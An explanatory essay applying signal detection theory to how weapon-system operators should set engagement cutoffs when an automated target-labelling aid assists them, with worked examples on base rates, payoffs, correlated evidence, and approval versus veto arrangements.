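# How human operators set decision thresholds when an automated aid helps them engage targets

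## The decision to engage, described by signal detection theory

An operator of a weapon system may have to decide whether to fire on an object that a software aid has already labeled "target" or "non-target". The operator considers that label together with whatever else the sensors show. Both the aid and the operator make mistakes. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of such yes-or-no decisions made on inconclusive evidence. Engineers developed it for radar and other electronic signals, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s to study human observers. Researchers can use it to calculate how much evidence an operator should require before firing, then compare that figure with what operators do.

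In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) list the question "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" alongside questions about tumours, explosives in luggage and tax returns. They argue that all these decisions have the same structure, so a result about mammograms can inform a decision about aircraft. An operator with an aid needs two thresholds, one for each label the aid can give. Both are adjustments of the single threshold that suits an unaided operator, so the unaided case comes first.

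### The task and its four outcomes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a deliberately simple version of the task. A system scans an area and detects everything in it. Each object is either a target, which the operator should engage, or a non-target that resembles one. The base rate is the share of objects that are targets. The operator can engage or abort for each object, so there are four possible outcomes.

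| | Operator engages | Operator aborts |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is a target** | Hit: the attack falls on a legitimate target | Miss: the target escapes and may go on to attack |
| **Object is a non-target** | False engagement: the attack may kill civilians or friendly forces | Correct rejection: the object passes unharmed |

Douer and Meyer note that a false engagement can cause collateral damage, fratricide (fire on one's own side) and the waste of scarce ammunition. These harms differ greatly in severity, but the calculation requires a single average value for all false engagements, whether a missile is wasted on a decoy or kills a family.

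The model also treats an operator who must act to authorise an attack the same as one who must act to stop it. The operator has the final say in both arrangements, and Douer and Meyer do not account for time. When there are only seconds to decide, the outcomes could differ, because if the operator runs out of time, the attack is aborted under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second.

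### Ability and policy

Signal detection theory represents the operator's evidence as a single score for how much an object looks like a target. Targets score higher on average, but scores vary, so a target under a tarpaulin may score low and a bus with a pipe on its roof may score high. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of targets and non-targets follow two normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread.

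The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An operator with a d' of 0 cannot tell targets from non-targets. Placing the zero of the scale halfway between the curves gives non-targets a mean of −d'/2 and targets a mean of +d'/2. The operator picks a cutoff, c, on this scale and engages every object that scores above it. The hit rate is the area under the target curve above c, and the false engagement rate is the area under the non-target curve above c.

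Because the curves overlap, no cutoff avoids both kinds of error. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, says the same of algorithms that pick out air passengers for extra screening. However accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap. In a hypothetical example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist reading mammograms starts acting on a 2% probability of cancer instead of 5%. The radiologist then finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but raises a false alarm for 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. Both pairs of figures correspond to a d' of roughly 1.65, so the radiologist is no better than before at telling women with cancer from healthy women.

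The cutoff is a policy that a commander can change with an order, whereas raising sensitivity (d') takes training, better sensors or a longer look. The percentage of correct answers depends on both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly recognises 16% of the new ones; the other's rates are 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of 2. The second person says yes more readily, with a cutoff one standard deviation below the midpoint.

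To separate the two, researchers convert the hit rate and the false alarm rate into z-scores, which are positions on a standard normal curve. Subtracting the false alarm z-score from the hit z-score gives d', and c is half their sum with the sign reversed. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, applied these measures to 79 soldiers in a virtual reality task. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to shoot an enemy or let a friend pass. The researchers made some figures ambiguous by blending the friendly and enemy patterns.

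The soldiers shot about 28% of the friendly figures with the blended patterns, against about 12% with the clear ones. Their d' was lower with the blended patterns, and their criterion had shifted towards shooting. Misses and false alarms brought the same penalty, an electric shock in one session and a harmless vibration in the other, so the procedure gave no reason to prefer one kind of error. Each soldier made only 15 shooting decisions per session, which makes the individual rates coarse, but the shift in criterion was large across the group. Ability (d') and policy (the criterion) are thus separate quantities, but one change in the picture can affect both. Clearer images would help with ability, and different instructions would help with policy.

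### Where the cutoff should lie

The best policy depends on what the four outcomes are worth. Write V for the value of each, and let p be the probability, given what the operator sees, that the object is a target. Engaging has the higher expected value when

p × (V(hit) − V(miss)) > (1 − p) × (V(correct rejection) − V(false engagement)).

The left side is what the operator stands to gain by engaging if the object is a target. The right side is what the operator stands to lose by engaging if it is not. Dividing through gives a condition on the odds:

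p / (1 − p) > (V(correct rejection) − V(false engagement)) / (V(hit) − V(miss)).

The right side is now the payoff ratio: what a correct decision gains over a wrong one for non-targets, divided by the same difference for targets. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the odds before looking, base rate / (1 − base rate), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. That ratio is the height of the target curve at the observed score divided by the height of the non-target curve there. The operator should therefore engage when the likelihood ratio exceeds

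β* = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × payoff ratio.

The response criterion, β, is the likelihood ratio an operator requires before engaging, and β* is its best value. Swets and colleagues credit β* to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954.

The first factor is the odds against a target. The rarer targets are, the stronger the evidence must be to justify engaging, because more of the high scores come from non-targets. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) shows how large this effect can be, using a hypothetical tuberculosis test with a d' of 1. The payoffs stay fixed and only the prevalence changes. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a figure for the United States, the test catches 14% of cases and flags 1.6% of healthy people when set to the best threshold. At 0.87%, a figure for Lusaka province in Zambia, the best threshold is low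 enough that the test catches 96% of cases and flags 78% of healthy people.

The payoff ratio compares differences in value between right and wrong decisions, so the benefit of being right counts as much as the harm of being wrong. If a miss would do little damage, perhaps because a second battery backs up the first, V(hit) − V(miss) is small, the ratio rises, and the operator should require stronger evidence before engaging. A ratio of 1 means that a correct decision matters equally for both kinds of object.

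It remains to turn β into a point on the evidence scale. At a score of c the two normal curves have heights proportional to exp(−(c − d'/2)²/2) for targets and exp(−(c + d'/2)²/2) for non-targets. When one divides the first by the second, the squared terms cancel and exp(d' × c) remains. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives

c = ln β / d'.

A cutoff of c = 0 lies at the midpoint between the distributions, where the curves cross and β is 1. An operator with this cutoff does not always engage. With a d' of 2, for example, the operator does not engage 84% of non-targets and 16% of targets. An operator who always engages has a cutoff far below every score, at minus infinity in the limit.

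### A worked example

Douer and Meyer use a base rate of 0.2 and a payoff ratio of 2/3 in their calculations, and we use the same values throughout. Four objects in five are non-targets, so the odds against a target are 4 to 1 and β* = 4 × 2/3 = 2.67. The operator should engage only when the evidence is at least 2.67 times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. For an operator with a d' of 2, the cutoff is ln 2.67 / 2 = 0.49, about half a standard deviation on the cautious side of the midpoint. This operator engages 69% of targets and 7% of non-targets.

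The 7% false-alarm rate still produces many mistaken attacks because non-targets outnumber targets. Of 1,000 objects, 200 are targets, and the operator engages 139 of them. The operator also engages 54 of the 800 non-targets. So 28% of the attacks fall on non-targets, even though the operator is following the best policy for these payoffs.

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe how to check such a result. For each cutoff, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the products. The best cutoff has the highest total. The table gives the totals for three cutoffs in terms of losses, where a miss is a loss of 1 and a false engagement is a loss equal to the payoff ratio.

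| Cutoff | Targets engaged (of 200) | Non-targets engaged (of 800) | Loss at payoff ratio 2/3 | Loss at payoff ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 127 | 116 | 1,174 |
| 0.49 | 139 | 54 | 97 | 551 |
| 1.79 | 43 | 2 | 159 | 176 |

With a payoff ratio of 2/3, the cutoff of 0.49 has the smallest loss, which agrees with the formula. The last column is for an operator who considers it nine times as important to be right about a non-target as about a target. For this operator, β* is 36 and the best cutoff is 1.79. With the same eyesight and the same objects as in the other column, the operator now lets 157 of the 200 targets go in order to engage only two non-targets.

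### Who sets the payoffs

A payoff ratio of 2/3 means the operator should fire on anything that is more than 40% likely to be a target. A ratio of 9 raises that threshold to 90%. Douer and Meyer chose 2/3 to illustrate a calculation, not to estimate what any armed force accepts. Choosing a ratio is a value judgement about the lives at risk from firing and from holding fire. Kaivanto and Steel state explicitly that signal detection theory connects values to thresholds but does not supply the values.

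Several people may make that judgement, and they may disagree. According to Douer and Meyer, the payoffs can reflect the values of the operator, the system's designers, or the organisation that deploys it, normally represented by a commander. The designers' values affect the threshold they program into the aid. An operator who fears killing civilians more than the designers did will want a stricter criterion than theirs, even if they agree on the facts.

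The harm of a false engagement also varies from case to case. Lynn and colleagues show in a worked example that raising and lowering the penalty for an error by the same amount moves the best cutoff by unequal amounts. The best cutoff for the average case is therefore not the average of the best cutoffs for the separate cases, so a commander who issues one rule for open desert and crowded streets cannot simply set the cutoff halfway between the best ones for each.

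One can also run the formula backwards, which Kaivanto and Steel call reverse engineering. Suppose an operator engages 69% of targets and 7% of non-targets. Those rates imply a d' of 2, a cutoff of 0.49 and a β of 2.67. If the base rate is 0.2, they also imply a payoff ratio of 2/3. If the base rate is 0.05, the odds against a target are 19 to 1, and the same rates imply a payoff ratio of 0.14, as though being right about a target mattered seven times as much as being right about a non-target. Kaivanto and Steel caution that these values would justify the threshold but may not be the ones the operator had in mind. The operator may have misjudged the base rate, or may have moved the criterion too little, as people in experiments commonly do.

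Sources of evidence on how operators behave differ in how many of the values in this formula are known. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the base rate and the payoffs, so they can calculate the best cutoff and measure how far people depart from it, but no lives are at stake. Combat identification experiments are closer to the soldier's task because participants must distinguish simulated friends from enemies with an aid that is sometimes wrong. Survey experiments ask people how they would treat advice about a target in a written scenario, and their answers may differ from their conduct under fire. Reports from deployed systems cover real engagements and deaths, but seldom give the base rate, the aid's error rates or the evidence the operator had, all of which are needed to calculate where the cutoff should have been.

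## Why an aided operator needs two cutoffs

With a base rate of 0.2 and a payoff ratio of 2/3, an operator with a d' of 2 does best with a cutoff of 0.49 if the sensors are the only evidence. An aid's label is extra evidence that makes a target more or less likely before the operator weighs what the sensors show, so the operator needs a different cutoff for each of the two labels. Robinson and Sorkin described this in 1985 as the contingent criterion model. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) says it has become the most common account of how people use aids that give yes-or-no answers. Douer and Meyer applied it to weapon systems.

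### From the label to the cutoff

Suppose the aid also has a d' of 2, and its designers assumed the same base rate and payoffs as the operator. Its cutoff is then also 0.49, and it labels 69% of targets and 7% of non-targets "target". Among 1,000 objects, 200 of them targets, it gives that label to 139 targets and 54 non-targets, so an object labeled "target" has a 72% chance of being one (139 out of 193). It labels the other 61 targets and 746 non-targets "non-target", so an object with that label has an 8% chance of being a target.

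This is Bayes' rule in whole numbers. If H is the aid's hit rate and F its false alarm rate, the general form is

P(target, given "target") = (base rate × H) / (base rate × H + (1 − base rate) × F).

For the label "non-target", 1 − H replaces H and 1 − F replaces F. The operator then uses the new probability in place of the base rate in the formula for β*. After "target", the odds against a target are 54 to 139, or 0.39, and multiplying by the payoff ratio gives a β of 0.26. After "non-target", the odds are 746 to 61, or 12.2, and β is 8.1. Since c = ln β / d', the two contingent cutoffs are

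- after "target": ln 0.26 / 2 = −0.67
- after "non-target": ln 8.1 / 2 = 1.05.

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2021) give a shorter way to calculate the two cutoffs. The operator multiplies the unaided β* of 2.67 by F/H after a "target" label, or by (1 − F)/(1 − H) after a "non-target" label. This aid is about ten times as likely to label a target "target" as it is a non-target, so after that label the operator can accept evidence one tenth as strong. It is about three times as likely to label a non-target "non-target" as it is a target, so after that label the operator needs evidence three times as strong.

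A β of 0.26 means that the operator should engage even when the sensors favour "non-target" by more than 3 to 1, because the aid's "target" label outweighs them. For scores between −0.67 and 1.05, the decision depends on the label. For example, the operator engages an object with a score of 0.5 only if the aid has labelled it "target". About three objects in eight fall in that band in this example. The band narrows as the operator becomes better at telling targets from non-targets.

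### What the two cutoffs achieve

The operator's overall hit rate is a mixture of the hit rates under the two cutoffs, weighted by how often the aid labels a target correctly or wrongly. The false engagement rate is a mixture of the same kind. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement on aided detection, sets out the formulas. They give these results for 1,000 objects:

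| Aid's label | Operator's cutoff | Targets engaged | Non-targets engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Target" | −0.67 | 132 of 139 | 20 of 54 |
| "Non-target" | 1.05 | 29 of 61 | 15 of 746 |
| Both labels (before rounding) | | 162 of 200 | 35 of 800 |

The operator and the aid together engage 81% of targets and 4% of non-targets, compared with 69% and 7% for either alone. The share of attacks that fall on non-targets drops from 28% to 18%. If a miss again counts as a loss of 1 and a false engagement as 2/3, the total loss falls from 97 to 62.

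In the first row of the table, the aid wrongly labels 54 non-targets "target", and the operator engages 20 of them. Without the label, the same operator would have engaged about four. An operator who follows the best policy is therefore a weak check on the aid's false alarms, but compensates by engaging very few of the 746 non-targets that the aid labels correctly.

The operator could instead keep the old cutoff of 0.49 and treat the label as a second vote, but this would discard the strength of the operator's evidence. A score just above 0.49 and a score of 3 would count as the same vote, although only the second should override a "non-target" label. Bartlett and McCarley describe several such voting rules, two of which go back to Pollack and Madans in 1964. If the operator engages only when both votes are for "target", the pair engages 48% of targets and 0.5% of non-targets. The loss is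 106, which is worse than having no aid. Engaging when either vote is for "target" brings the loss to 89. Settling disagreements by a coin toss leaves the loss at its unaided level of 97, because the operator and the aid have the same hit and false alarm rates in this example.

The coin-tossing operator would still engage more often after "target" than after "non-target". Bartlett and McCarley point out that in experiments, any habit of agreeing with the aid produces two different rates of engagement, so finding two rates does not show that people shift a cutoff as the model describes.

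### The aid's own threshold

Designers can make an aid apply the label "target" more or less readily without changing its sensitivity, and this choice determines how informative each label is. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the operator and the aid both have a d' of 1, half of all events are signals, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. The aid's cutoff is −0.3, so it gives an alert for 79% of signals and 42% of non-signals. Without the aid, the operator's best cutoff is −0.693. An alert lowers it by 0.63 to −1.321, and the absence of an alert raises it by 1.01 to 0.313. An aid that gives alerts readily produces many false ones, which makes an alert weaker evidence, but it misses few signals, which makes the absence of an alert more informative. If the aid's cutoff were +0.3, the sizes of the two shifts would be reversed.

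The next table applies the same reasoning to the weapon example. The aid's d' stays at 2 and only its cutoff changes.

| Aid's cutoff | Aid's hits and false alarms | Chance of a target after "target" | Chance of a target after "non-target" | Operator's cutoffs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93%, 31% | 43% | 2% | −0.06 and 1.66 | 67 |
| 0 | 84%, 16% | 57% | 5% | −0.34 and 1.32 | 61 |
| 0.49 | 69%, 7% | 72% | 8% | −0.67 and 1.05 | 62 |
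| 1.5 | 31%, 1% | 93% | 15% | −1.46 and 0.67 | 79 |

The best cutoff for an aid working alone would be 0.49, but a cutoff of 0 is slightly better when an operator works with it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, concluded more generally that setting an alarm to its own best threshold does not give the best performance from the alarm and the person together. The difference here is one unit of loss, but the calculation above leaves out the operator's workload, and Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from choosing the threshold with workload in mind.

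It also assumes that the operator examines every object. Douer and Meyer let the operator engage an object whatever the aid labels it. If the system presents only the objects labelled "target", the operator cannot use the second cutoff and loses every target the aid has missed. With the aid's cutoff at 0.49, the loss rises from 62 to 81. Lowering that cutoff to 0 reduces the loss to 68, so such a system needs an aid that applies the label "target" more readily.

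Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested how an alerting system's threshold affected student pilots, who kept a cursor inside a box while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the system caught 78% of conflicts and gave false alerts for 29% of harmless aircraft. In a second, it caught 91% and gave false alerts for 47%. The first system was 2.7 times as likely to alert for a conflict as for a harmless aircraft, and the second only 1.9 times as likely. But the second system was about six times as likely to stay silent for a harmless aircraft as for a conflict, compared with about three times for the first.

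When more of the alerts were false, the pilots followed them less, as the formula requires. They also did better at the cursor task and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted the gain on the cursor task, reasoning that pilots need to check the traffic display less if they can trust that no alert means no conflict. They concluded that a higher false alarm rate can be worth accepting. Their argument depends on where people direct their attention, which the contingent criterion model does not represent. It may not apply to an operator whose only task is to judge targets.

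### What the operator has to know

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate separately, since a single accuracy figure is not enough. The aid in the example labels 88% of objects correctly, but a device that labelled everything "non-target" would be right 80% of the time even though its labels would be worthless.

The operator must also know the base rate of targets in the area where the system is working. If a manufacturer tests the aid on images, half of which show targets, an object labelled "target" has a 91% chance of being one. With the same aid, the chance is 72% at a base rate of 0.2 and 35% at a base rate of 0.05. At 0.05, the operator's cutoff after "target" should be 0.11 instead of −0.67.

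Douer and Meyer also assume that the operator and the designers value the outcomes alike, which matters for how much the operator should rely on the aid. They further assume that these values do not depend on the aid's label. But an operator might reasonably expect more blame for killing civilians whom the aid had labelled "non-target" than for killing those it had labelled "target". The payoff ratio would then differ between the two labels, and the cutoffs would be further apart than the aid's accuracy justifies.

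Meyer and Kuchar also assume that an alert leaves the operator's own evidence unchanged. They cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto that casts some doubt on this assumption. People seemed to have a different sensitivity after an alert, possibly because the alert made them look more carefully.

### When operator and aid look at the same image

The derivation multiplies the odds after the label by the likelihood ratio of the operator's evidence. This is correct only if the label and the operator's evidence are independent given what the object really is. The operator and the aid will still agree often, since both respond to real targets. But non-targets that fool the aid must be no more likely than other non-targets to fool the operator, and the same must hold for targets the aid misses. Douer and Meyer suggest that this may be the case when the operator and the aid use different properties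 of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature.

It fails when the operator and the aid use the same picture. If a pipe on the roof of a bus leads the aid to give the bus a high score, the pipe may well mislead the operator too. In the extreme case, the operator and the aid give every object the same score. The label then adds no information, and the operator should keep the cutoff at 0.49 whatever the label is.

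An operator who wrongly assumes independence will use cutoffs of −0.67 and 1.05 instead. Every object labelled "target" scores above 0.49 and so passes the cutoff of −0.67, while every object labelled "non-target" scores below 0.49 and so fails the cutoff of 1.05. The operator therefore always agrees with the aid, and the pair performs as well as the aid alone. Anyone reading the records would mistake the aid's single judgement for two independent ones that agree.

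The outcome is worse if the aid labels objects "target" more readily. With the aid's cutoff at −0.5, an operator who assumes independence uses a cutoff of −0.06 after a "target" label. If the operator's and aid's scores are identical, the operator engages every object above −0.06, including 140 of the 800 non-targets, compared with 54 without the aid. The loss rises from 97 without the aid to 122 with it, although the operator has followed the formula exactly and expects a loss of 67.

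These examples involve two problems that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes in a model of people estimating a quantity. First, when the aid's evidence overlaps with the person's, the aid adds less information, and no policy can recover what is lost. Second, a person who mistakes the overlapping evidence for new evidence counts it twice, which a better policy would avoid.

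*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calculates when double counting makes an assisted person less accurate than the same person alone. In the model, the AI reports both a verdict and the strength of its evidence. Someone who ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight can be harmed only if they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. Even then, a strong enough AI still helps. With an overlap of 90%, for example, an operator with a d' of 2 would be worse off with any aid whose d' is below about 1.8. Giving the AI less weight reduces the harm. At half weight, harm begins only when the overlap exceeds 75%.

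People and machines share more evidence on some tasks than on others. Using data in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model, Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at about 20% for mathematics, 4% for physics and close to zero for moral reasoning. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between a person being right and a model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. These results suggest that a person is a more independent check on an AI model than a second model would be, but not as independent as the formula assumes.

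In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people monitor a system with an automated alarm, and varied whether the person and the alarm received independent, partly independent or dependent information. The more their information overlapped, the worse the person and the alarm together distinguished normal from abnormal states. In the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought were more realistic, the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

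Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found double counting among 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that worked from the same images. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

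Agarwal and colleagues considered two explanations. Radiologists might give the AI too little weight, or they might treat its prediction as independent of their own reading. Giving it too little weight could not by itself make anyone less accurate, since even a small weight on useful evidence helps. Treating the prediction as independent could, and the model that fitted the data best included both errors. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The figures do not transfer to targeting, because the AI supplied probabilities instead of a binary label and the study measured accuracy against the judgment of an expert panel. But an operator who checks an aid's label by looking at the picture it has just classified is in a similar position. A second sensor, or knowledge of what happened in the area an hour earlier, would give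 the operator evidence that the aid lacks.

### Approving an engagement and vetoing one

In policy debates, an operator "in the loop" must approve each engagement, while one "on the loop" can veto an engagement that will otherwise go ahead. Douer and Meyer's model gives both operators the same pair of cutoffs, −0.67 and 1.05, because the label, the evidence and the payoffs are the same for both.

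The running example shows how much approval and veto differ when time is short. Suppose the operator runs out of time to decide on one in ten of the objects labelled "target". Under approval, those engagements lapse, so the number of targets engaged after that label falls from 132 to 119, and the number of non-targets from 20 to 18. Under veto, those engagements go ahead, and the totals are 133 targets and 24 non-targets.

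Which arrangement is better depends on the payoffs. When the operator has no time to look, the label is the only evidence, and it gives a 72% chance of a target. That is above the 40% needed to engage at a payoff ratio of 2/3, so veto is better there, but below the 90% needed at a ratio of 9, where approval is better. A commander who cares far more about sparing non-targets than about missing targets therefore has a reason to insist on approval, which the model misses because it does not include time.

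The formula can account for effort by adding a small penalty for acting. The penalty applies to engaging under approval and to stopping an engagement under veto. If it is one twentieth of the penalty for a miss, the cutoff after "target" rises to −0.61 under approval and falls to −0.73 under veto. These shifts are slight, and the effort of pressing a button surely deserves a far smaller penalty when lives are at stake. A large difference between the two arrangements in practice would need another cause that the model leaves out, such as lack of time, reluctance to overrule the system, or the common tendency to leave a default in place.

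## How the cutoffs move as the operator's discrimination improves

The cutoffs of −0.67 after "target" and 1.05 after "non-target" suit an operator with a d' of 2. Another operator may be better or worse at telling targets from non-targets, and the same operator will do better in daylight than in fog. These differences change d', which moves both cutoffs even if the aid, the base rate and the payoffs stay the same.

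### Why the cutoffs converge

The operator's own d' plays no part in the two response criteria (β), 0.26 and 8.1. It matters only in the last step, c = ln β / d'. Before rounding, the logarithms of the two criteria are −1.34 and 2.10, so the cutoffs are

- after "target": −1.34 / d'
- after "non-target": 2.10 / d'.

Doubling the operator's discrimination, d', halves the distance between each cutoff and the midpoint, with one cutoff on either side. Douer and Meyer derive this as a step in their proof that better operators contribute more to the outcome.

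The cutoff for objects labelled "non-target" falls as d' rises because the evidence strengthens faster along the scale. At a score of c the likelihood ratio is exp(d' × c), so moving up by one standard deviation multiplies it by 2.7 for an operator with a d' of 1 and by 55 for an operator with a d' of 4. Both operators need a likelihood ratio of 8.1 before they engage an object with this label. The weaker operator needs a score of 2.10 to reach that ratio, which few objects have, while the stronger one needs only 0.52.

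### The gap between them

Subtracting one cutoff from the other gives the cutoff gap:

gap = (ln β after "non-target" − ln β after "target") / d'.

As before, each β is the unaided β* multiplied by (1 − F)/(1 − H) after "non-target" or by F/H after "target". The base rate and the payoff ratio enter only through β*, which cancels, and what remains is

gap = ln[ H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H)) ] / d'.

The expression in square brackets is the aid's odds ratio. In the example, the odds that the aid labels a target "target" are 139 to 61, and the odds that it gives a non-target the same label are 54 to 746, so the ratio is about 31. Its logarithm is 3.44, which makes the gap 3.44 for an operator with a d' of 1 and 1.72 for an operator with a d' of 2.

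A commander who changes the payoffs therefore shifts both cutoffs by the same distance, without changing the gap between them. The payoffs can still affect the gap indirectly, because designers use them to choose the aid's threshold. If the designers move the aid's cutoff from 0.49 to 1.5, its odds ratio rises from 31 to 71 and the gap for an operator with a d' of 2 widens to 2.13. But the loss also rises, from 62 to 79, so a wide gap does not show that an aid is useful.

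Meyer and Kuchar write that the best difference between the cutoff settings does not depend on the operator's sensitivity or on the payoffs. This is true when the difference is measured in ln β, as they go on to do, but the distance between the cutoffs on the evidence scale does depend on sensitivity.

### What operators of different ability should do

The table gives the best policy for four operators who use the same aid. The last column gives the share of all objects that score between the two cutoffs. The operator engages these objects after one label but not after the other.

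| Operator's d' | Cutoffs | Gap | Targets engaged after "target" | Non-targets engaged after "target" | Targets engaged after "non-target" | Objects decided by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 and 2.10 | 3.44 | 97% | 80% | 6% | 82% |
| 2 | −0.67 and 1.05 | 1.72 | 95% | 37% | 48% | 38% |
| 3 | −0.45 and 0.70 | 1.15 | 97% | 15% | 79% | 14% |
| 4 | −0.34 and 0.52 | 0.86 | 99% | 5% | 93% | 5% |

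The operator with a d' of 1 approves 80% of the non-targets that the aid has wrongly labelled "target" (44 of 54) and catches only 6% of the targets that the aid has missed. This happens even though the operator is attentive, knows the aid's error rates and follows the best policy for these payoffs. Having this operator check every engagement lowers the loss only from 97 to 94.

Telling the weak operator to be more sceptical would not help. If a commander orders this operator to stop at least half of the aid's false alarms, the cutoff after "target" must rise from −1.34 to −0.5. At that cutoff, the operator also rejects 16% of the real targets that the aid has found. The loss rises to 100, so the operator and the aid together do worse than the aid alone. If the commander thinks the extra caution is worth the additional missed targets, the payoff ratio of 2/3 was wrong. If the ratio was right,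 the operator needs a better view of the objects to stop more false alarms without missing too many targets.

Approval rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. An operator with a d' of 1 should approve 92% of all "target" labels, and an operator with a d' of 4 should approve 72%, which is about the share of those labels that are correct. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that an operator was careless because they approved nine labels in ten. The operator may have had little chance of seeing anything that would justify a refusal. That could be grounds for criticising the whole arrangement, but not for accusing the operator of blind trust.

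As d' rises from 1 to 4, the gap between the cutoffs shrinks to a quarter of its size, while the share of objects that the label decides falls much faster, from 82% to 5%. The share falls faster because the scores of targets and non-targets also move away from the middle of the scale, where the gap lies.

### Why convergence need not mean less trust

The table shows the aid's label changing the decision less often as operators get better at discriminating, but this does not mean they should believe the label less. Douer and Meyer's proof describes the weight that the human gives to the automation as falling to zero, which is a fair description of how often the label changes the decision but a misleading one of how much the operator should believe it.

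The difference is easiest to see in log-odds, where separate pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds of a target = ln(base rate / (1 − base rate)) + label + d' × score.

The base rate contributes −1.39. A "target" label adds ln(H/F), which is 2.32, and a "non-target" label subtracts 1.12. These amounts are the same for every operator. Only the last term, the operator's own evidence, changes with ability. For a target with an average score, d'/2, this term is d'²/2, which is 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 for operators with a d' of 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The label therefore has less influence on decisions as d' rises, because the operator's own evidence grows relative to it.

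In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) work through a case that makes the same point with the aid used here. An operator with a d' of 1.5 sees something that strongly suggests a non-target, but the aid labels it a target. Without the operator's observation, the label would raise the probability of a target from 20% to 72%. With the observation, it raises the probability from just under 1% to 8%. Douer and Meyer conclude that the label has only a limited effect, which is right in terms of probability, but the label multiplies the odds by ten in both situations. The operator can therefore give the label its full weight and still have good reason to reject the object, since 8% is far below the 40% at which engaging becomes worthwhile.

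The label reduces a skilled operator's loss by almost as large a percentage as a less skilled operator's. For an operator with a d' of 4, the aid lowers the lowest possible loss from 14.5 to 10.3 per 1,000 objects, a reduction of about 30%, compared with 36% for the operator with a d' of 2. At a d' of 4, the label determines the operator's decision for only one object in twenty, but those objects have scores near the middle of the scale, where the operator is most likely to be wrong.

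This affects how researchers should measure trust. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) treats a larger gap between a person's two cutoffs as a sign of greater trust in the system. That works only for comparing people of equal ability. In the paper's experiment, the best gap with the more accurate of two aids was 3.9 for participants with a d' of 1 and 1.7 for participants with a d' of 2.3 (most participants' actual gaps were smaller than the best ones). With the less accurate aid, the best gaps were 1.6 and 0.7. A participant with the smaller gap in either pair could be giving the label the same weight as one with the larger gap. Multiplying each person's gap by their d' removes the difference, because it turns the gap back into a difference in ln β.

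### When better discrimination means more engagement

So far the cutoff after "target" has been negative and has risen with d', while the cutoff after "non-target" has been positive and has fallen. The direction depends on the sign of ln β. As d' increases, the cutoff rises from below the midpoint if the criterion β is less than 1 and falls from above it if β is greater than 1. If β is exactly 1, the cutoff stays at the midpoint for any d'.

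The two cutoffs lie on opposite sides of the midpoint whenever the designers set the aid's threshold using the operator's base rate and payoffs. Such an aid labels an object "target" only if the aid's evidence would justify engaging it, so an operator whose own evidence favours neither side should follow the label. The same holds for "non-target". Both cutoffs can lie on the same side only if the aid's threshold does not suit the operator's base rate and payoffs.

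Suppose an operator with a payoff ratio of 20 uses the same aid, which its designers tuned for a ratio of 2/3. The operator should engage only when a target is at least 95% likely. A "target" label brings the probability to 72%, so the operator needs further evidence of nearly 8 to 1. After "non-target", the operator needs evidence of 244 to 1. The logarithms of both evidence ratios are positive, so both cutoffs are above the midpoint and fall as d' rises.

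| Operator's d' | Cutoffs | Targets engaged after "target" | Non-targets engaged after "target" | Objects decided by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 and 5.50 | 6% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.03 and 2.75 | 49% | 2.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.69 and 1.83 | 79% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.51 and 1.37 | 93% | 0.6% | 4% |

An operator with a d' of 1 approves about 6% of the aid's correct "target" labels, compared with about 93% for an operator with a d' of 4. The weaker operator almost never sees evidence that meets such a demanding standard, so the best policy is to hold fire nearly always. As d' rises from 1 to 4, the number of targets engaged rises from 8 to 174 out of the 200 in every 1,000 objects.

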